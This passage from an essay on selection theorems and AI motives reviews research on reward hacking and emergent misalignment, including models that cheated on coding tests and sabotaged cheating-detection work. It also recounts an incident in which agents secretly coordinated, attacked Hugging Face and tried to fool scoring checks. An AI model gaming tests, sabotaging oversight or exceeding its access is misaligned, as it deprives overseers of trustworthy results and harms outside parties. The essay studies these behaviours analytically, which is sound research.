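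A rough calculation shows how much the outcome in such an account depends on the starting point. Suppose one model has all three motives from the invoice example. The wish to do the task begins with 98% of the influence over the model's actions, the wish for a high score with 1.9% and the wish for later influence with 0.1%. Suppose also that 1% of tasks can be passed only by cheating, and that each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its average reward, then rescales the total to 100%. The average reward is then 0.99 for the first motive and 1 for the other two. After 1,000 rounds, the first has about 0.2% of the influence, the second 95% and the third 5%.

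Selection on only one task in a hundred has nearly eliminated the wish to do the task. But the wish for a high score is still 19 times as strong as the wish for influence, as it was at the start. Real training adjusts a single interconnected network and may not keep motives separate like this, so the percentages mean little. The ratio is instructive because more training of the same kind would never change it.

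The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might revise its motives by reflecting on them, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". Its author expects that once AI systems have better memory and communication, they will influence one another's motives after release, much as culture influences people's.

### Characters learned from human text

A third account focuses more on what the model is like before reinforcement learning. By then, a language model has learned to predict vast amounts of text, and to do this well it must model the people and fictional characters in that text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training mainly selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

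One way to predict what rewarding an action will do is to ask what sort of character would have taken it. In 2025, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. A programmer who secretly plants weaknesses in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, although the code was the same.

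Inside versions of GPT-4o that had gone wrong in this way, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. They could strengthen or suppress the behaviour by adjusting the pattern. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence that the training drew on something the model had already learned from text.

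Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of a model's behaviour the account covers. Networks trained from scratch to play chess or Go become very good at winning without learning any characters, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked. It gave the result it preferred a probability of 88% and the other 1%. The version of the model that had only learned to predict text usually gave the two results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had apparently affected the model's predictions even when it was writing the user's part of the dialogue.

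They think the account could become less useful as reinforcement learning grows, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

### After rewards for cheating

The clearest experiment on rewarded cheating, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), also came from Anthropic. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it documents or instructions describing ways to fool coding tests, such as making a program quit with a success code. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where these tricks worked.

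The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about hiding bad goals, although nobody had rewarded it for either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for research into detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

In another version, the instructions included a line saying that fooling the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded behaviour was almost the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The persona account predicts this difference, because cheating with permission doesn't imply bad character.

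The behavioral selection model is compatible with the result, since it allows tendencies from before the reinforcement learning to matter, but it wouldn't have predicted the effect without some account of those tendencies. The result is harder to explain if the AI's only motive is to get a high score. Such an AI might have a reason to sabotage a cheating detector, but no obvious reason to help a malicious user. The result fits easily with Turner's position, because an AI can learn to cheat and become generally malicious without valuing reward for its own sake.

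The researchers taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

A smaller study from 2025, *School of Reward Hacks*, found something closer to a desire for high scores. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate about 1,000 answers that exploited flawed scoring methods, mostly on harmless tasks such as writing a short poem. The trained models tended to choose less knowledgeable graders, and GPT-4.1 also gave some malicious answers on unrelated subjects. But the models were trained by imitation, not reinforcement, so the study is evidence about what models infer from examples of cheating rather than about what reward selects for.

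### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of text. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

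METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood to examine the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most recruits. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
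|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for the attack seemed to be learning about the scoring program for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30%. The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

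This looks like strong evidence that the agents wanted a passing score more than they wanted to do the task as instructed. It also shows how much behaviour depends on belief. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the secret strings, and METR understood that submitting one would have earned full marks. The agents held back because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them, and they put great effort into fooling a check that didn't exist. Someone who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed, could easily have concluded that they wanted something other than a pass.

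The findings don't establish that the agents were reward optimisers in Turner's sense. His definition depends on whether an agent would choose to do the task without getting the reward, and an agent can't choose that when the task is impossible. The agents' behaviour also fits a kludge, such as a habit of looking for another way to pass whenever the intended one fails.

The agents helped each other in ways that are hard to explain if each wanted a high score for itself. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn about the scoring program. Many of these agents already believed that they would be disqualified, so they thought they had little to lose. Still, agents usually shared discoveries freely without any clear benefit to their own tasks, and METR didn't notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. This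 fits the persona account, since loyalty to a team is a familiar trait of human characters. Training may be a simpler explanation. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

The agents showed little sign of planning for long-term influence. They sought login details and control of computers, as one would expect from Bostrom's thesis, but mostly to get past the scoring program. They often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about evading people. This is some evidence against scheming as the main motive, though a scheming model might avoid writing down its reasons.

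The table is also less exact than it looks, because METR had GPT-5.6 Sol assign the reasons from what the agents wrote and didn't have time to check its work carefully. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The 100 agents were also unusual, because they had all found the message board and joined the attack. A better way to study what they wanted would be to give similar agents tasks they could complete honestly, along with an easier way to fool the tests, and vary whether they expected anyone to score the result.

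## From an idealised model to a real system: how to check a selection argument

A theorem about selected agents applies to real agents only if some process selects them in the way the theorem assumes, over situations like those the theorem covers. For each of the main cases, the table lists the assumptions on both points, the predictions and how accurate the predictions turned out to be.

| Case | What does the selecting | Environment class | Conclusion | Test | Outcome |
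|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fig wasps | Mechanism: natural selection | Figs in which the offspring of n mothers mate | Behaviour: the share of sons is (n − 1)/(2n) | Counts of males and females | Close fit |
| Lac proteins in *E. coli* | Mechanism: the fastest growers take over | One constant lactose concentration | Behaviour: cells make the amount that gives the fastest growth | Evolution in the laboratory | About the predicted amounts within 500 generations |
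| Firms | Mechanism, which Friedman barely specified: profitable firms grow | Competitive markets | Behaviour: firms act as if maximising profit | Mathematical models of industries | Holds in some models, fails in others |
| Traders | Mechanism: trade moves wealth to better forecasters | Complete markets with equally patient traders | Behaviour: the most accurate trader ends up with the wealth | Proofs and counterexamples | Holds for this class, can fail in incomplete markets |
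| Coherence | Criterion: no sure losses | Every series of trades that could exploit the agent | Behaviour: the agent acts as if maximising expected utility | Counterexamples, and questions to language models | Fails for agents with preferential gaps, though large models rarely give cyclic answers |
| World models | Criterion: a limited failure rate | Every goal up to some depth | Behaviour: choices reveal how the environment works | Recovery from agents in a world of 20 states | Worked, with agents designed to learn a model |
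| Modules | Mechanism: simulated evolution with changing goals or costly connections | Small recognition tasks | Structure: separate modules | Simulations | Costs produced modules; results for changing goals were mixed |
| Belief states | Mechanism: gradient descent on prediction errors | Sequences from a small, known process | Structure: beliefs about hidden states in a simple layout | Regression on the network's activity | The predicted fractal appeared |
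| Grid cells | Mechanism: gradient descent on position errors | Simulated walks | Structure: units that fire in a triangular grid | More than 11,000 networks | Depended on how researchers described position |
| Power-seeking | Criterion: optimal or retargetable choices | Worlds where one action leaves more outcomes open | Behaviour: most reward functions favour that action | Proof, for goals that count equally | Unknown for the goals that training produces |
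| Motives | Mechanism: reinforcement learning | Training tasks and their scoring programs | Structure: the motive behind rewarded actions | Training that rewarded cheating | Depended on whether the instructions allowed cheating |

Predictions were most successful when researchers knew the mechanism and had fixed or measured the environment. Predictions about structure were less successful than predictions about behaviour, except those about belief states, because a network without the right information would predict badly. These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so the pattern is only suggestive.

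### Where the inference breaks

A criterion has no effect unless some process enforces it. For example, Carol's circular preferences among drinks cost her nothing if nobody in her town sells cocoa.

A selection process can spread only variants that arise and that survivors pass on. People with one sickle-cell gene and one normal gene do best where malaria is common, but even if everyone had that combination, half of all children would lack it.

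Selection can also be too weak or too brief. If one type gains on another by a factor of e^g each round, its total gain after N rounds is e^(gN), so selection has little effect until gN is well above 1. For the lac proteins at 0.1 mM of lactose, gN is about 5 after 500 generations, but it is only 0.02 after a century for a trader competing with someone who puts the chance of a wet year at 0.59 instead of 0.6.

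Real environments may lack the situations that would expose a weakness. For example, an agent that looks for red things can be mistaken for one that looks for doors if every door in training is red.

Different structures can also produce the same behaviour. Fig wasps in crowded figs lay roughly the share of sons we would expect if they counted their rivals, but they produce that share by laying most of their sons first.

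Sometimes the selection criterion already assumes the conclusion. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The same algorithm then recovers that model. They acknowledge that this variant assumes the agent has a world model, so it can't be evidence that agents have one.

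### Shimi's list and the step he left open

Shimi described how each step of an argument for a structural constraint could fail. The last column of this table applies his objections to the courier firm, where the predicted structure is a street map.

| What the author argues | How a critic can break it | Among the couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection finds agents with the structure more easily | It finds many agents without the structure easily too | Recruits memorise enough routes in a week to keep their jobs |
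| Most selected agents have the structure | Most of them lack it | A survey finds that few of the survivors own a map |
| Agents with the structure are easier to sample from the selected set | The real selected set is different, and agents without the structure are easier to sample from it | The author assumed deliveries all over the city, but the firm serves ten addresses |
| A particular way of sampling agents usually yields the structure | The real process has different odds, or can reach different agents | The firm recruits from a rival whose couriers never use maps |
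| The theorem's mechanism is the one at work | The real mechanism differs enough to change what survives | The manager dismisses whoever complains most |

The real environment also has to fit the theorem's description and contain enough variety for the selection to work.

After an argument passes these checks, we still have to decide what its conclusion means for the real system. Shimi thought that most applications of theorems go wrong at this step, and he had no method for checking this step. Suppose a theorem proves that surviving couriers choose their turns as if they consulted a map. This could mean that each courier has a map, or only that a map is a convenient way for an outsider to describe her choices.

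To test whether a neural network uses a world model, researchers find activity that seems to represent the state of the world, alter it, and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. This is like redrawing a street on a courier's map to see whether she takes a wrong turn. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to prove that a network has a world model risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds well to every such change must already have a causal model. The risk seems smaller if researchers predict the change in behaviour beforehand, since the network can then fail the test. Methods that translate a network's activity into a description of the world have a different problem, because some of the world model may be in the translation method rather than the network.

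### What false assumptions can support

All these theorems rely on idealisations, and philosophers disagree about how a model with false assumptions can support a conclusion about the world. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed studying one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. Levins called a result shared by all the models a robust theorem, because it doesn't depend on the details of any one model. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg defended this approach in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), where he read Levins as justifying the use of multiple idealised models.

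Weisberg has illustrated robustness with a model of predators and prey. If there are V prey and P predators, a simple version is

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = abVP − mP,

where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a measures how often predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey eaten. The numbers stay constant when V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. A poison that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the prey become more numerous and the predators less so. For instance, with r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators. A poison that adds 0.2 to both death rates changes this to 700 prey and 80 predators.

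The model unrealistically assumes that the prey have unlimited food. If there is only enough food for 2,000 prey, the numbers go from 500 prey and 75 predators to 700 prey and 45 predators. The assumption about food affects the number of predators, but with either assumption the prey increase and the predators decrease.

The world-model theorems pass part of this test. Richens and colleagues, Nayebi, and Cifuentes made different assumptions about how the agent chooses and how often it may fail, but in each version an agent that does well on tasks that depend on some probability must act on information about that probability. The size of the error varies between versions, so the general result deserves more confidence than any particular bound. By contrast, the claim that changing goals produce modules did not hold when the simulation chose parents differently.

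Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models is weak evidence if all of them are false, since they may agree because they share a false assumption. This concern applies to the world-model theorems, because all three versions rely on tasks that work like bets, and none penalises the agent for taking a long time.

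In *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright contrasted economic models with Galileo's experiments. Galileo removed disturbances such as friction to find out what one cause does by itself, which is useful to know even where there is friction. Economists, she argued, have few general principles to work from, so they have to add assumptions about the structure of a model economy before they can derive anything. One of her examples was a model in which unemployed people lose their skills, so firms offer fewer jobs and unemployment persists. This conclusion depends on details such as workers living for exactly two periods, and the proof doesn't show what would happen in an economy without those details.

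Cartwright would therefore ask which assumptions a selection theorem's conclusion depends on. Nayebi proves, for example, that if two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tasks, and neither remembers distinctions that low regret doesn't require, then both must divide past situations into the same groups in memory, however each agent encodes those groups. Without the assumption about memory, one agent could remember many details that the other doesn't, so competence alone does not make the agents alike.

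The economist Robert Sugden took a more favourable view of models in *Credible Worlds* (2000). He discussed Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins sit on a board and any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind moves. The coins end up sharply segregated even if the rule lets them stay where their own kind is in the minority. Although no city resembles the board, Sugden thought we could treat it as an imaginary city and reason from it to real ones, much as we might reason from cities we have studied to one we haven't. He thought we should be more willing to do this if the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about how things work, like the world of a realistic novel.

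Hamilton's model does well by this standard because its wasps lay eggs and mate inside figs much as real ones do. A world in which an agent faces bets on every possible consequence of every action is much less credible. But credibility is partly a matter of taste, and many economists found Friedman's account of firms believable before anyone had worked out the conditions under which it holds.

### Selection without agents

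The reader who compared selection theorems to the bound on sorting thought that *Selection Theorems* was too narrow because it covered only agents, and proposed that the theorems cover every product of optimisation, including trained networks, living things and algorithms that people design. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't fit the usual idea of an agent, and developers might train the first very capable AI mostly this way. We can describe any physical system as an agent, even a calculator, but that doesn't help us predict what a calculator will do.

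One of the reader's examples was the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces when used to find the square root of 2. The method repeatedly replaces a number x with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, and it approaches the square root of 2 from any positive starting point. The proof of this convergence shows what the process will produce, and calling the number an agent would not change the proof.

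The proposal has a drawback, because the world-model theorems depend on the agent receiving goals and choosing actions to achieve them. A theorem without those premises would need others in their place. The work on belief states is a good example, since it covers networks that only predict.

### Checking a claim about coding agents

Suppose someone claims that an AI agent that completes long software tasks must contain an accurate model of its computing environment. The natural support for this claim is the theorem of Richens and colleagues, whose premises we can check one at a time.

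The theorem assumes a deterministic agent. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. The versions by Nayebi and Cifuentes largely solve this problem.

We can't tell from a theorem about a whole system's behaviour which part of the system contains its model of the environment. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares four versions of a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. All four can use files and run Python. They differ in whether the agent must keep its theory of the game as a program it can run, and in how it must organise, simplify and test that program. The agent's best model of the environment may therefore be in a file rather than in the network.

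The theorem also assumes that the agent always sees the full state of its environment, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that never change. Ordinary computers violate all three assumptions. The agent sees only the output of the commands it has run, it can't restore a deleted file without a backup, and a package may work differently after an update.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to hidden states, and his proof applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Once the agent has chosen a side of the bet, it can do as well as possible by acting at random until the right situation has come up often enough, because it has unlimited time and doesn't need to know when it has achieved the goal. An agent choosing at random among 50 keys would need about 10¹⁷ keystrokes, on average, to type one particular ten-character command. Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for taking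 time might make his theorem false. He also points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Software tasks usually have time limits, and people often judge the work by something the agent can observe, such as whether the tests pass.

A long software task may be a very shallow goal, because depth doesn't depend on how many steps each part takes. "Eventually reach a state in which all the tests pass" has a depth of 1 even if it takes 500 commands, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that depth.

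Even when an agent has a deep goal, we can infer a probability from its behaviour only if it has to choose between options that depend on that probability. If it must commit to either installing a ready-made package or compiling the program itself, its choice shows only roughly how the two chances of success compare. A closer estimate would require many similar choices at different odds, which ordinary work seldom provides.

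The agent may also look things up instead of knowing them beforehand. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes how coding agents query unfamiliar software to learn about it and use logs to resolve errors. The theorem's bets don't allow this, because the agent has to choose a side before it tries anything. If it could try the package first, it could choose well without knowing anything about the package beforehand.

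When a mistake is permanent, an agent can't rely on observing an action's results instead of having a model that predicts them. For example, it can't safely run a command to find out whether the command will erase a customer's database. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about evolution: an animal that might die in a failed attempt has to succeed without practice. However, their theorem excludes environments with permanent mistakes, so it doesn't cover the cases where a coding agent most needs a model.

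"Accurate" is also too strong. Lu and colleagues point out that success on the web often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a form, and that an agent can succeed while being completely wrong about things that don't affect its task. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy for one goal reveals about its environment. With n states and m actions, it reveals n log₂ m bits, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. If every action in every state had one definite result, a complete model of that environment would need 100 × log₂ 20, or about 432 bits.

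A result in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) suits coding agents better. The paper proves that agents that can carry out intentions expressed in language, across many tasks, must have *partial* world models. These predict the effects of the actions that would achieve those intentions and can ignore the rest. In the paper's experiments with robots at a table, agents using partial models had fewer options to search through and earned higher rewards than agents using full ones.

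Researchers can also test a system's predictions directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained to predict exactly what a computer terminal will display after a series of keystrokes. One set of instructions specifies a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, where a partly downloaded file must still appear in file listings after a failure. Many agents that could do useful work on such a machine probably could not predict its output exactly.

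Nayebi proposes a less demanding test. The agent chooses between betting that something will happen, such as a program running without errors, and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose the lotteries have chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the agent prefers the program to every lottery up to 65% and prefers the lottery from 75%, it has put the program's chance at about 70%. With K lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error of these estimates is at most

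2r + 1/(4K²).

For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, this gives a typical error of at most 0.15. With a single lottery at even odds, the limit is 0.5 even if the agent is perfect, because its choice shows only whether the chance is above or below a half.

The selection argument still supports the claim that if a coding agent does well on average over a family of tasks, and success on a fair share of them depends on some clear-cut fact about its environment, then information about that fact must usually reach the agent before it has to act. The information may come from the network, from the agent's notes or from inspecting the machine, and it needs to be only as accurate as the agent's choices require.
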